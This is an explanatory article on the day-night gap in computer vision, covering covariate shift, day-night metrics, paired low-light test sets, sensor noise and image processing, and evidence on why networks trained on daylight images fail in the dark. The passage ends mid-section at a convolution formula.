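# The day-night gap in computer vision: why recognition fails in low light and how the failure is measured

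## What the day-night gap is

The day-night gap is the drop in a computer vision model's score on the same task when it is given dark images instead of well-lit ones. Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as the name of an object in a photograph or the location of every pedestrian in a street scene, marked with a box. Almost all current computer vision systems are neural networks, which are programs containing very many adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by running example images through the network and adjusting them to bring its outputs closer to the right answers.

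Public datasets are predominantly daytime, according to *PEPR* (2026), a proposal for training networks that work better at night. The paper adds that ordinary colour cameras lose visual cues and blur more in low light. Yet a car's camera has to detect pedestrians at night as well as during the day, and a household robot has to work in dim hallways. In this literature, "night" often means low light in general, including indoors.

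### Training images, test images and covariate shift

A network learns from one collection of images and is then used on others. Statisticians treat each collection as a sample from a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of an image x and its correct label y. If the training and test distributions are the same, a good score on held-out examples is a fair forecast of performance in use. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift, and it can make the forecast useless.

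No method can handle every possible distribution shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme example in which the images stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" swap meanings. No method could detect this change from the images alone, so researchers have to assume that some relationship in the data stays the same.

The most common assumption is covariate shift: the images change, the right answers do not. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), which credits the idea to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, states it as two conditions:

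P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x), while P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x)

The first condition is that the probability of each answer given an image stays the same, and the second is that images can become more or less common. Night seems to fit both conditions well, since a bicycle leaning on a wall at noon is still a bicycle at midnight, and only its picture has changed.

A model can fail at night even though the correct labels are the same as by day. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), a doctoral thesis, attributes this to what the model has learned to rely on. Some parts of an image have a stable relation to the label, while others go with it only because of where the training images came from. For instance, a network trained on daytime images might learn to recognize a car by the dark shadow under it, which is no longer a good clue after sunset.

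The standard statistical remedy for a mismatch between training and test data is to give more weight during training to examples that resemble the test data. This works only if every kind of test image has some chance of appearing in the training set, so it can't help when the training set contains no night images.

The gap therefore depends as much on the model and its training data as on the night. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes a case where no gap appeared. The model was trained on images from BDD100K, a driving dataset, with roughly equal numbers from daytime and other times of day. It had to list which of nine kinds of object each image contained, and it did slightly better on non-daytime images than on a mixture of both. Balanced training data may be only part of the explanation, because this task is coarse and other studies of the same kind of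 images had found that performance dropped on finer tasks.

### What else changes after dark

Covariate shift is an idealisation, and real night scenes depart from it in several ways. One is that the contents of the scene change. For *DrivIng*, Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) drove one route of about 18 km by day, at dusk and at night, with the same car and cameras. Annotators marked an average of 20.6 objects per frame by day and 12.8 at night, which the researchers attribute mainly to the rhythm of city life. There were fewer objects of every type at night, though the mix of types stayed much the same.

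Wildlife camera images show the same kind of change. In the training images that *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes, 508 of 3,176 daytime pictures (16%) contained no labelled object, compared with 161 of 3,702 night pictures (about 4%). A change in how often each label is the correct answer is called label shift. It can raise or lower a model's score even if darkness doesn't make objects harder to recognize.

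Recorded weather also differs between day and night images. According to the counts in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), BDD100K's training set has 7,551 overcast images by day and 72 at night, compared with 12,454 clear images by day and 22,884 at night. Some of this difference may come from the tagging, since an overcast sky is hard to tell from a clear one after dark. Either way, comparing day and night images in this dataset also means comparing different mixes of weather tags.

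The last departure is the most awkward because it affects the labels that models are scored against. *Dark Model Adaptation* (2018) labelled night-time street images pixel by pixel and marked pixels as "void" where there was too little light to be sure what they showed. Skipping these pixels leaves some of the hardest parts of the night out of the score, but counting them penalises a model for missing objects that no one could have identified from the image.

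Sometimes the correct answer to a question about a scene changes between day and night. *EgoNight* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions about videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, gives the example of an open door at the end of a hallway. The view through it is of trees by day and city lights at night.

### Encoders, features and scores

A neural network processes an image in steps called layers. Each layer takes in numbers, does a fixed kind of arithmetic on them using values learned in training, and passes the results on. The first layer receives the pixels. Most of the layers form the encoder, which turns the image into a feature vector, a list of often several hundred numbers that the rest of the model uses to make its decision. Many of the encoder's layers produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers that still follow the layout of the image. In a simple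 classifier, one final layer after the encoder converts the feature vector into a score for each possible class.

The metric depends on the task. Top-1 accuracy, the usual score for classification, is the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct. Mean average precision (mAP), common in object detection, is higher when a model finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms, and is averaged over object classes. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is used when a model labels every pixel. For each class, the number of pixels that both the model and the annotator assign to it is divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, and the results are averaged over classes.

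Comparing raw day-night gaps across benchmarks is risky, if only because mAP can measure different things. Rößle and colleagues count a detection as correct if it lands within a set distance of the real object, and average the scores over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. In place-recognition studies, mAP is a score for ranked lists of photographs.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The absolute gap is the day score minus the night score, in percentage points. The relative gap is that difference divided by the day score.

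Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) give a widely used example in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*. They trained ResNet-18, a small 18-layer network, on daytime photographs of ten kinds of everyday object, then tested it on day and night photographs from CODaN, a dataset they assembled from existing collections. Averaged over three training runs, this baseline network correctly classified 80.39% of the day photographs and 48.31% of the night photographs.

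Absolute gap: 80.39 − 48.31 = 32.08 percentage points

Relative gap: 32.08 ÷ 80.39 = 0.399, or about 40%

For every ten correct answers by day, the network gave about six by night. Scores varied between runs by only around one point, so chance in training cannot account for the loss. The size of the relative gap depends on the baseline. Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, and the network lost closer to 46% of its accuracy above that level.

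Two measures are better than one because they can disagree. Rößle and colleagues tested one detector that used cameras and another that used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with its own laser pulses:

| Detector | Day mAP | Night mAP | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 35.9 | 22.4 | 13.5 points | 38% |
| Lidar | 79.3 | 66.1 | 13.2 points | 17% |

The camera and lidar models lost a similar number of points at night, but the camera model lost more than twice as large a share of its daytime score. Lidar does not need daylight, and Rößle and colleagues attribute its loss to there being fewer objects nearby. Some of the camera's loss presumably has the same cause. Each model was trained and tested on data from the same time of day, so these figures do not show how a day-trained model performs at night. The night models also had fewer than half as many labelled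 objects to learn from as the day models, which probably lowered their scores.

The relative gap has a precedent in research on image damage such as noise and blur. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) divides a detector's score on degraded images by its score on clean ones, and the relative gap is one minus a ratio of that kind. The ratio separates robustness to darkness from better performance in all conditions. But the ratio alone can make a poor model look good. A model that scored 20% in daylight and 19% at night would have a relative gap of only 5%, though it would be of little use by day or night. The benchmark also requires the clean and degraded scores, which reveal this problem.

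### Lost score and feature distance

Researchers use "the gap" to mean both the loss in score and the feature gap, which is the distance between a network's internal responses to well-lit and to dark images. Lengyel and colleagues computed such a distance between feature maps and found that dimming the light shifted the responses in every layer they examined in their baseline network. The two meanings often appear together. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) uses distances between distributions to check how closely artificial night images match real ones, and uses the rate of missed pedestrians to measure how much worse a detector trained by day performs in the dark.

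The gap in recognition score and the distance between day and night features are different quantities. Measuring the score requires labels, while the feature distance can be computed from unlabelled images, which is much of its appeal. Neither determines the other. A broken network that produces the same feature vector for every image has a feature gap of zero but recognises nothing. Darkness could also shift a feature vector a long way, but only in components that the final layer ignores, so the distance would be large and the score would not change. Experiments are needed to show whether the two go together in working networks.

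### Paired and unpaired test sets

To attribute a drop in score to the light, a test must keep the scene, viewpoint, camera and labels the same. Most test sets are unpaired, meaning that their day and night images show different places and objects. CODaN is unpaired, so its 32-point drop includes the effect of every difference between its day and night photographs. *FOUND* (2025) describes the shift from clear days to clear nights in its street images as a test of "illumination-only shifts", and reports that one earlier detector fell from 51.3 to 36.9 mAP. Using only clear weather removes one source of difference, but the streets and traffic can still vary.

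A paired test set has a well-lit and a dark image of each scene, taken from the same viewpoint. To capture such pairs, Lee, Rim and colleagues (2023), in *Human Pose Estimation in Extremely Low-Light Conditions*, put two cameras behind one lens, with a beam splitter dividing the light between them, and covered one camera with a filter that let through a hundredth of the light. Both shutters fired together, so even moving people matched across the two images. Annotators marked the positions of body joints on the bright image, and the same labels apply to the dark one, in which a human viewer can barely see anything.

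A network trained on the well-lit images scored 68.8 in average precision on well-lit test images and 11.5 on their dark counterparts, an absolute gap of 57.3 points and a relative gap of 83%. The people, poses and labels were the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues also trained a network only on the dark images, and it scored 24.6 in the dark and 1.6 in good light. If darkness only removed information, this network should have found the bright images easy, so the mismatch between training and test images evidently lowers accuracy by itself, in both directions. Mismatch does not explain the whole gap, because even the network trained in the dark scored far below 68.8 on dark images.

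Other ways of making pairs of bright and dark images take less effort. *Technique Report of CVPR 2024 PBDL Challenges* (2024) describes the Low-light Instance Segmentation dataset, which pairs a long exposure with one 10 to 100 times shorter. This suits scenes where nothing moves between shots. Zhang and colleagues rendered indoor scenes by computer and repeated the same camera path under different lighting. For real places, they filmed by day, then played the video on a phone at night so that the person wearing the camera could retrace the walk. Even then, only eight of their twelve question types could have the same answer for day and night.

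Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with the lamps on or off and the camera settings varied. The composition never changed, so this is about as close to pure covariate shift as a real camera can get. But a screen emits light, so switching off the lamps does not darken it as it would darken a mug on a table. The follow-up dataset in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) uses objects that emit no light, under a wider range of lighting.

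A street photographed by day through a dark filter shows only the headlights and lit windows that were on in daylight, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such paired images may differ from ones taken at night. They therefore added 360 photographs taken in real darkness with two other cameras. Researchers can use these to rank models at night, but not to measure any model's day-night gap, because the photographs have no well-lit counterparts.

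## What low light does to an image

### Photon counts and shot noise

Light reaches a camera sensor as separate photons. During an exposure, each pixel converts the photons that strike it into electrons, and the camera converts their charge into a number. Photons arrive at random, so even under a steady lamp, a pixel that collects 100 photons on average might collect 92 in one exposure and 107 in the next. This variation is called shot noise. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a pixel that collects N photons on average has a typical error of √N. That error is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and about 32% at 10.

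The camera's electronics add an error when they read out the pixel, even in total darkness. If this read noise has a standard deviation of r electrons, the two variances add up, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

SNR = N / √(N + r²)

where N counts the photons that the pixel detects.

| Photons detected | SNR with r = 3 | SNR with r = 0.3 | SNR with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
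| 100 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

Some specialised cameras already reach the third column, including the one in *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026), which has read noise below 0.3 electrons. Such a sensor helps a great deal at one photon per pixel but hardly at all at 100, where shot noise dominates. Even an ideal sensor with no read noise would produce a grainy image in the dark, according to *Dynamic Low-light Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors* (2020).

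In *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025), Goesele, Andersen and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the number of photons a pixel can collect, assuming a perfect lens and sensor and a mid-grey surface. For a green pixel one micrometre wide behind an f/1.8 lens, the limit is about 51 photons per lux per second of exposure. A typical family room has about 50 lux, so an exposure of a hundredth of a second yields about 26 photons and an SNR of 5. By a common rule of thumb, an image is acceptable at an SNR of 10 (100 photons) and excellent at 40 (1,600 photons). *Burst Photography for Learning to Enhance Extremely Dark Images* (2020) describes extremely dark outdoor photographs as ones taken at 0.2 to 5 lux with exposures of a thirtieth to a tenth of a second. Under those conditions, the same small pixel would collect between 0.3 and 26 photons.

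Lux alone is a poor guide to how dark an image will be, because a larger pixel or a longer exposure collects more photons from the same scene. People see well enough at 50 lux, but in images from the camera used for *E-VLA* (2026), a robot-control model, objects were barely visible when the light was under 75 lux, and most pixels fell below 20 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

### Noise from the electronics

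The single number r hides several sources of noise, which Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, measured separately. They worked with RAW images, which are the sensor's readings before the camera processes them into an ordinary picture. In their model, a RAW value D depends on the number of electrons I that the light releases and on the gain K, the factor by which the camera amplifies the signal:

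D = K · (I + shot noise) + read noise + row noise + quantisation noise

If the last three terms have a combined variance V, the variance of D is K²I + V. Dividing the signal KI by the square root of this gives I / √(I + V/K²), which is the earlier formula with r² = V/K².

Read noise comes from heat and from the circuits in each pixel. Engineers usually model it as a bell curve centred on zero. Wei and colleagues took pictures in a dark room with the lens cap on and found that extreme values were more common than this curve predicts. The average was also not zero, because each colour channel had its own small constant offset. Nobody would notice the offset in daylight, but brightening a dark image a hundredfold multiplies the offset too and gives the whole picture a colour cast.

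Row noise is a random error that all the pixels in one row share because of the way the sensor reads them out. It appears as horizontal bands. Quantisation noise is rounding error. The camera records whole numbers, so each value can be wrong by up to half a step.

Wei and colleagues tested which parts of the noise model matter by training the same denoising network on increasingly realistic artificial noise and running it on real dark photographs from a Sony camera. They scored the output by its peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which rises as the output gets closer to a clean long exposure. On photographs that needed 300-fold brightening, the network scored 32.3 when trained with the standard model, which uses bell curves for both shot and read noise. True Poisson counts raised the score to 33.7, more frequent extreme values to 34.6, and the colour offsets to 36.3. Row and quantisation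 noise added only 0.2, bringing the score to 36.5, the same as training on real pairs of noisy and clean photographs.

The full model beat the standard one by 4.2 decibels at 300-fold brightening and by 2.3 at 100-fold, so the details of the electronics matter more as the scene gets darker. *Learning Physics-Informed Noise Models from Dark Frames for Low-Light Raw Image Denoising* (2023) also describes the standard model as limited in low light. But decibels measure how faithful a picture is, and noise might affect a recognition network differently, for example if it forms faint bands that resemble edges.

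### The price of collecting more light

A photographer can collect more light by leaving the shutter open longer, but anything that moves during the exposure then blurs. Opening the lens wider also collects more light, but it reduces the depth of field, the range of distances at which objects look sharp. Most phones have a fixed aperture and cannot do this. A flash lights only nearby objects and can distort their colours.

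Raising the gain, which cameras label ISO, brightens the image without collecting more light. It multiplies the signal and the shot noise by the same factor, so the noise becomes easier to see. Bright areas also reach the maximum pixel value sooner.

Goesele and colleagues calculated how much light a head-worn camera needs to limit both blur and noise, using head movements from 100 recordings of people wearing camera glasses during everyday activities. At a fairly coarse resolution of 2 arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree) per pixel, an exposure of 5 milliseconds kept the blur within one pixel in fewer than 35% of frames. Keeping half the frames sharp required an exposure of 2.6 milliseconds. At that exposure, a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 required about 800 lux, more than the 500 lux of a bright office. In a 50-lux family room, noise or blur would severely degrade almost every image. The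 trade-off between blur and noise is similar for a camera on a moving robot or car, but much less severe for one on a tripod.

Phones avoid part of this problem by taking a burst of short exposures, aligning them and merging them. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) explains that averaging frames of a static scene reduces noise by a factor of the square root of the number of frames, so 16 frames give an SNR four times as high as a single frame's. But alignment is hardest in the dark, because noise can hide the details that the software has to match. Most cameras also choose exposure settings automatically, and Baek and colleagues note that these settings are meant to please people and may not suit a recognition model.

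### From sensor readings to a picture

A camera's image signal processor (ISP) turns RAW readings into an ordinary picture. Manufacturers arrange its steps differently, but the typical sequence described by Delbracio and colleagues starts by subtracting the black level, the small positive value that the sensor outputs when no light reaches it. If the signal is only a few units above the black level, an error of one unit in that subtraction is large relative to the signal. The colour offsets that Wei and colleagues measured are errors of this type.

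The next step is demosaicing. On most sensors each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so the ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. In the dark, the neighbouring values are noisy too, and interpolation spreads each error over several pixels. This turns fine grain into coloured blotches, which are harder to tell from real texture.

White balance removes the tint of the light source by dividing each colour channel by the estimated strength of the light in that channel. Under an orange street lamp the blue channel is weak, so the ISP strongly amplifies both its signal and its noise. The estimate is also less reliable at night. Automatic methods estimate the light from the scene's colour statistics, often by searching for grey surfaces. *RL-AWB* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that noise distorts these statistics and that small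 changes in an algorithm's settings can produce very different estimates. If lamps of different colours light the scene, no single correction is right for the whole image.

Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Dark-ISP*, write the main colour steps as a product of matrices:

I′ = C · B · W · I

Here, I holds a pixel's four RAW values (red, blue and two greens), W applies the white balance, B merges the two greens and C converts the result to standard colours. The matrices apply the same multiplications and additions to signal and noise, so apart from averaging the two greens, they do little to make a weak signal clearer.

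Denoising is meant to separate noise from detail, usually by averaging pixels that look alike. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ILLRAW* that it can also remove fine structures, particularly in dark areas and near overexposed ones. Weaker denoising preserves the detail but leaves more noise.

The ISP applies the tone curve near the end of processing. RAW values are proportional to the amount of light and have 10 to 14 bits, or 1,024 to 16,384 levels. The finished picture usually has 8 bits per colour, or 256 levels. The curve brightens the shadows and compresses the highlights, which helps a weak signal by giving dark tones a larger share of the 256 levels. The ISP then rounds the values and usually saves the picture as a JPEG, a compressed format that discards some fine detail.

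### Rounding to 256 levels

A short calculation shows what rounding does to a dark picture. Photographers measure exposure in exposure values (EV), a scale on which each step down halves the light recorded. Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, a low-light test for models that answer questions about images, darken well-lit pictures by a chosen number of steps. They scale each pixel value x to between 0 and 1, undo an approximate tone curve with an exponent (gamma) of 2.2, reduce the light, and apply the curve again:

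x_lin = x^2.2

x′_lin = 2^(−ΔEV) · x_lin

x′ = (x′_lin)^(1/2.2)

Together, the three steps multiply x by 2^(−ΔEV/2.2). The table shows the result for a white pixel, which starts at 255, at each of the five exposure drops used in the test.

| Drop in EV | Light remaining | White pixel becomes | Levels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 136 | 137 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 72 | 73 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 39 | 40 |
| 7.5 | 1/181 | 24 | 25 |
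| 9 | 1/512 | 15 | 16 |

A drop of 9 EV multiplies each pixel value by 0.0587 and reduces the 256 levels to 16. Surfaces with values of 100 and 105 both become 6. Brightening the image turns both into 102, so it doesn't restore the difference between them.

The result would be worse without the tone curve. If the file stored the amount of light in 256 equal steps, a white pixel would fall to 255/512, just under half a step, and every pixel would round to black. A 14-bit RAW file at the same exposure would still have about 33 levels, and brightening it before the conversion to 8 bits could preserve them all. A 10-bit file would have only three levels. This loss is one reason cameras amplify a weak signal before they digitise it.

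This calculation leaves out noise. Park and colleagues add it in a second version of each picture to test the two effects separately.

### Why night is more than a darker day

Sunlight falls on a street from one direction, with almost the same colour and strength everywhere, while light at night comes from many lamps, some of them moving. *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation in the Dark* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how changes in brightness mostly follow the texture of objects by day, but at night the bright peaks around lamps swamp that texture. The strongest edge in part of a night image may therefore be the border of a pool of light on the road.

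Lamps also create effects that most daytime scenes lack. Diffraction at the aperture, or a scratched or dirty lens, turns a point of light into glare and streaks. Headlights reflected off wet or polished surfaces change the apparent colour and texture of the road and produce bright shapes where there is no object.

A single exposure often cannot capture both a headlight and an unlit kerb. Each pixel can hold only so much charge, and once it is full it records no more light, so the area around the headlight becomes a uniform white patch. But the colour channels do not always fill up together. Wang and colleagues show a RAW image in which the green channel is close to saturation in a bright area while the red channel still shows the outlines of objects.

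Colour fades in the dark parts of the image because a pixel's colour depends on the differences between its red, green and blue values, and when all three are small, noise can easily exceed those differences. Lamps that emit almost no blue light also make a blue car and a black one look nearly the same, and white balance cannot restore the difference.

In *Day-to-Night Image Synthesis for Training Nighttime Neural ISPs*, Punnappurath, Abuolaim and colleagues (2022) used these differences to make night images from daytime RAW photographs. They removed the tint of daylight, dimmed the image, relit it with typically five to seven simulated lamps of random colour and position, and added noise. Networks trained on the results rendered real night photographs more accurately than networks trained on daytime images that had only been dimmed. This supports the view that night images differ from daytime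 images in more than brightness, at least for rendering colours. The researchers did not test recognition.

Even this recipe leaves out the dark gaps between street lamps and the glare around them. It multiplies each pixel by a weighted average of the lamp colours, with weights that add up to one, so the tint varies across the picture far more than the brightness does.

### Lost information and unfamiliar information

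Some of these changes destroy information, while others leave it in the image in an unusual form. No later step can recover what the sensor did not record or what the ISP discarded. Software can fill in missing details with a plausible guess, but it bases the guess on other images. If a darker or oddly tinted image still contains the details, suitable conversion or training could make them usable.

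An image loses information most clearly when too few photons reach the camera. *One Photon, Many Worlds* (2026) simulates a camera whose pixels record only whether at least one photon arrived. Many different scenes fit a single such frame, and a generative model can produce a range of them. The range narrows as the camera records more photons. Saturation and rounding also make different scenes produce the same image, but a better exposure or a finer file format could have prevented that. Darkness is harder to correct for because the scene itself limits how many photons there are to collect.

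Guo and colleagues estimated how much accuracy object detectors lose because of the file format. They trained detectors on LOD, a set of 2,230 real low-light RAW photographs, and processed each photograph with the same standard ISP, once from a version with reduced bit depth and once from the full RAW data. A detector with a 50-layer network reached a mean average precision of 59.1 with the reduced version and 67.3 with the full data. On artificially darkened images, the difference almost disappeared (21.4 against 21.5). The researchers had made those RAW files from ordinary pictures, so the extra bits probably held little real detail.

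The same experiments show the effect of unfamiliar data. An ISP cannot add information about the scene, so any improvement in detection must come from presenting the same information in a more usable form. On dark RAW photographs from another Sony camera, a detector scored 19.7 after demosaicing alone and 28.3 after the standard ISP. The detectors had trained on the type of image they were tested on, but their starting weights came from ordinary pictures. But for a Nikon camera the two scores were almost equal (27.6 and 27.4), so the benefit depends on the camera.

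One likely cause, described by Wang and colleagues, is that RAW values crowd into a narrow range near zero in low light. The brightness differences remain but are much smaller than those in ordinary pictures. *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) also identifies this crowding as a cause, says it makes training harder, and concludes that RAW data is not inherently "machine-friendly".

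This may be why RAW images do not always improve detection. Wang and colleagues report that replacing ordinary images with RAW ones on the low-light part of another dataset raised one detector's score from 16.1 to 16.7 and another's from 15.2 to 18.5. But they also cite earlier results on LOD in which detection was slightly worse with RAW images than with ordinary ones, 58.5 against 59.4.

Denoising the image first does not reliably help either. On LOD, Guo and colleagues found that a separate denoising network made the full RAW images look cleaner but slightly lowered the 50-layer detector's score, from 65.1 with demosaicing alone to 64.7. Denoising raised the score of a smaller, 18-layer detector from 59.7 to 61.2.

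The amount of information an image must retain depends on the task. In *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors* (2020), Gnanasambandam and Chan classified images at one photon per pixel or less, using a sensor that counts photons and a network trained for such noisy data. Each pixel's signal-to-noise ratio is at most 1 at that level, but an object covers many pixels, and classifying it requires much less information than reconstructing the image.

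## Why trained networks fail on dark images

There are three common explanations for why a network trained mostly on well-lit images does badly at night. The first is that the training set has too few dark images. The second is that dark images lack information the task requires. The third is that the information is present, but the change in light alters the network's features so much that its later layers give the wrong answer.

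These explanations lead to different predictions about what would close the gap. If networks fail only because dark images are scarce in the training set, adding some should close it. If dark images lack the information needed for recognition, no amount of training will close it. If darkness shifts the features a network computes, correcting those features or training on artificially darkened images should help, even without new photographs taken at night. Scarcity and feature shift overlap, because a network usually becomes stable under a change in its input by training on examples of it.

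### How few training images are dark

Loh and Chan (2018), in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, counted the low-light images in three datasets widely used to train and test object recognition. They found about 565 in COCO (0.23% of its images), 450 in ImageNet (0.03%) and 353 in PASCAL VOC (1.34%). Their own dataset, ExDark, has 7,363 low-light photographs of 12 kinds of object. Most came from web searches for words such as "dark" and "nighttime", and the rest from phones, films and existing datasets. Lengyel and colleagues later used ExDark as one of their sources for CODaN.

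Video datasets are only a little better. Zhang, Doughty and Snoek (2022), in *Day2Dark*, measured the share of dark videos in six datasets for recognising activities such as running or opening a window. It ranged from 1.9% in EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person cooking videos, to 8.3% in Kinetics-Sound. The other four had between 3.2% and 4.9%. A video counted as dark if its average brightness Y was at most 40 on a scale of 0 to 255, with the brightness of each pixel given as

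Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.144B

The standard weight for blue is 0.114, which makes the three weights add up to 1. The printed weights add up to 1.030, so a white pixel would have a brightness of about 263 on a scale that ends at 255. This is probably a misprint. If the printed weights were actually used, a grey frame with a true brightness of 39 would be measured as 40.2, so only videos very close to the threshold would change groups.

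A bigger weakness is that Y describes the finished video, not the light in the room. A camera that raises its gain in a dim kitchen can produce a video above the threshold, and black cupboards in a well-lit kitchen can bring a video below it. Even a truly dark video can show its activity clearly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone blowing out candles, where the candles light the action.

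### Adding dark images to the training set

Loh and Chan tested the effect of a scarcity of dark training images with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it further on mixtures of bright images from COCO and dark images from ExDark, keeping the total number of images the same, and then ran two extra tests with different totals.

| Training images | Accuracy on bright images | Accuracy on dark images |
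|---|---|---|
| Bright only | 62.75% | 43.15% |
| 90% bright, 10% dark | 63.31% | 48.89% |
| Half bright, half dark | 61.18% | 58.45% |
| Dark only | 46.30% | 62.58% |
| Dark only, half the total | 40.46% | 55.52% |
| All bright and all dark, twice the total | 63.31% | 63.71% |

The scarcity of dark training images clearly contributes to the failure. Replacing a tenth of the bright images with dark ones raised accuracy on dark images by 5.7 points without lowering accuracy on bright images. But training on an even mixture gave worse results on each kind of image than training on that kind alone. Loh and Chan took this as a sign that bright and dark images form separate groups that need separate modelling.

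The paper's additional tests weaken that inference. The even mixture contained only half as many dark images as the dark-only set, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of dark images fixed. With half the dark images, adding an equal number of bright ones raised accuracy in the dark from 55.52% to 58.45%. With all the dark images, accuracy rose from 62.58% to 63.71%. The network trained on everything beat the dark-only network on dark images and the bright-only network on bright ones. With about 2,600 dark test images, each score has a sampling error of around one percentage point, so the smaller gains could be chance, but none of these results suggest that adding bright images reduces accuracy on dark ones.

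Training on more bright images also improved accuracy on dark ones. When Loh and Chan used every COCO image of the 12 object types instead of a small sample, accuracy on dark images rose from 43.15% to 50.84%, while accuracy on bright images fell by about one percentage point. The network's poor accuracy on dark images was therefore partly due to a general lack of variety in its training images. Some of the gain may not be real, though, because ExDark includes pictures taken from COCO, and a few of the test images may have been in the larger training set.

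ExDark and COCO differ in more than lighting. ExDark photographs mostly show whole objects, while many objects in COCO are tiny or partly hidden. A network trained on ExDark therefore learns these other traits of the dataset as well as the effects of darkness.

The same problem affects Loh and Chan's map of the network's features. They took the feature vector of each test image from the network trained on the even mixture and plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a flat map. Bright and dark images fell into clearly separate regions, which surprised Loh and Chan because brightness should not matter for naming an object. But every bright image came from COCO and every dark one from ExDark, so the map separates the two datasets as well as the two lighting conditions.

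Images from different sources can produce detectably different network responses even when they show the same classes. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) compared images of the same classes from Caltech-256, an object dataset, and from the Bing search engine. A linear classifier could tell almost perfectly which source a batch of 64 images came from, using only the means and variances of a network's responses. Single images would be harder to sort, because averaging over 64 images makes a small difference easier to detect. Comparisons within ExDark give better evidence that light itself affects the features. Very dark images tended to cluster together, and so did twilight images. Even there, lighting is correlated with subject. Many of the boat photographs were taken at twilight or under strong lamps, and these lay together on the map.

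A test on street scenes also suggests that networks fail in the dark because their training data contains too few dark images. *Image Segmentation via Divisive Normalization* (2024) compared networks that label every pixel. Some were trained on real daytime streets from the Cityscapes dataset, and others on images from the driving simulator CARLA, which look less like real streets but include some night scenes. On real streets, the Cityscapes networks had an mIoU of 0.75 by day and 0.24 at night, while the CARLA networks had 0.50 by day and 0.31 at night.

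### Rare dark videos and rare bright videos

If networks failed on dark videos only because such videos are rare in activity datasets, accuracy should also fall on very bright videos, which are rare too. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two kinds of network. SlowFast is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across each frame. Swin-T is a transformer, which divides the picture into patches and computes each patch's features partly from those of other patches. The accuracy of both dropped sharply below a brightness of 40 but did not drop on the very bright videos.

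The features behaved in the same way. For each activity, Zhang and colleagues picked 50 channels (feature maps that a layer produces) at random and averaged their responses over the videos in each brightness range. The responses were often similar at every brightness above 40, but some changed dramatically below it. In Swin-T, two of the 50 channels for the action "take out" changed this way. The researchers conclude that the failures come from a shift in the features as well as from a lack of dark training videos.

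This is a good argument that rarity isn't the only cause, but rarity could still be a necessary one. A video with a brightness of 160 still has clear edges and colours, so a network trained at a brightness of 80 can probably handle it. A video with a brightness of 20 has far more noise and fewer distinct brightness levels. Rarity may reduce accuracy only when the rare images also look very different from the common ones. If so, scarcity and shifting features are parts of the same explanation.

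Dark videos might also show harder activities. Sound offers a rough check, because a soundtrack doesn't depend on the light:

| Dataset | Input | Day accuracy | Dark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | Pictures | 37.0% | 26.6% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | Sound | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| Kinetics-Sound | Pictures | 82.2% | 77.2% |
| Kinetics-Sound | Sound | 59.3% | 51.5% |

In EPIC-Kitchens, the sound-only network did no worse on dark videos, so there is no sign that the dark videos show harder activities. In Kinetics-Sound, it lost more points than the network that used pictures, so some or even all of the five-point visual gap there could come from what the dark videos contain rather than from the low light. The dark groups have only 372 and 303 clips, so most of their scores are uncertain by two or three points.

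Zhang and colleagues then trained the picture-only network with 8,800 extra dark videos, which had no labels and showed none of the activities it was meant to recognize. This raised its accuracy in the dark on EPIC-Kitchens only from 26.6% to 27.9%. After the same training, a network that also used sound, and changed the role of sound depending on how clear the picture was, reached 35.6% in the dark. Sound made little difference by day (37.6% with it, 37.2% without). It may help in the dark because the pictures have lost information that the soundtrack can replace, or because the information is still in the picture but the network cannot use it. Removing every labelled dark video from the training set lowered the score of the network with sound only to 35.1%, so it evidently did not need labelled dark videos once it had trained on unlabelled ones.

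### Noise and contrast in the first layers

The early layers of a convolutional network apply small filters that respond to simple patterns such as edges. Each filter multiplies a few neighbouring pixel values by learned weights, adds a learned constant and, in most networks, turns negative results into zero:

output = max(0, w · x + b)

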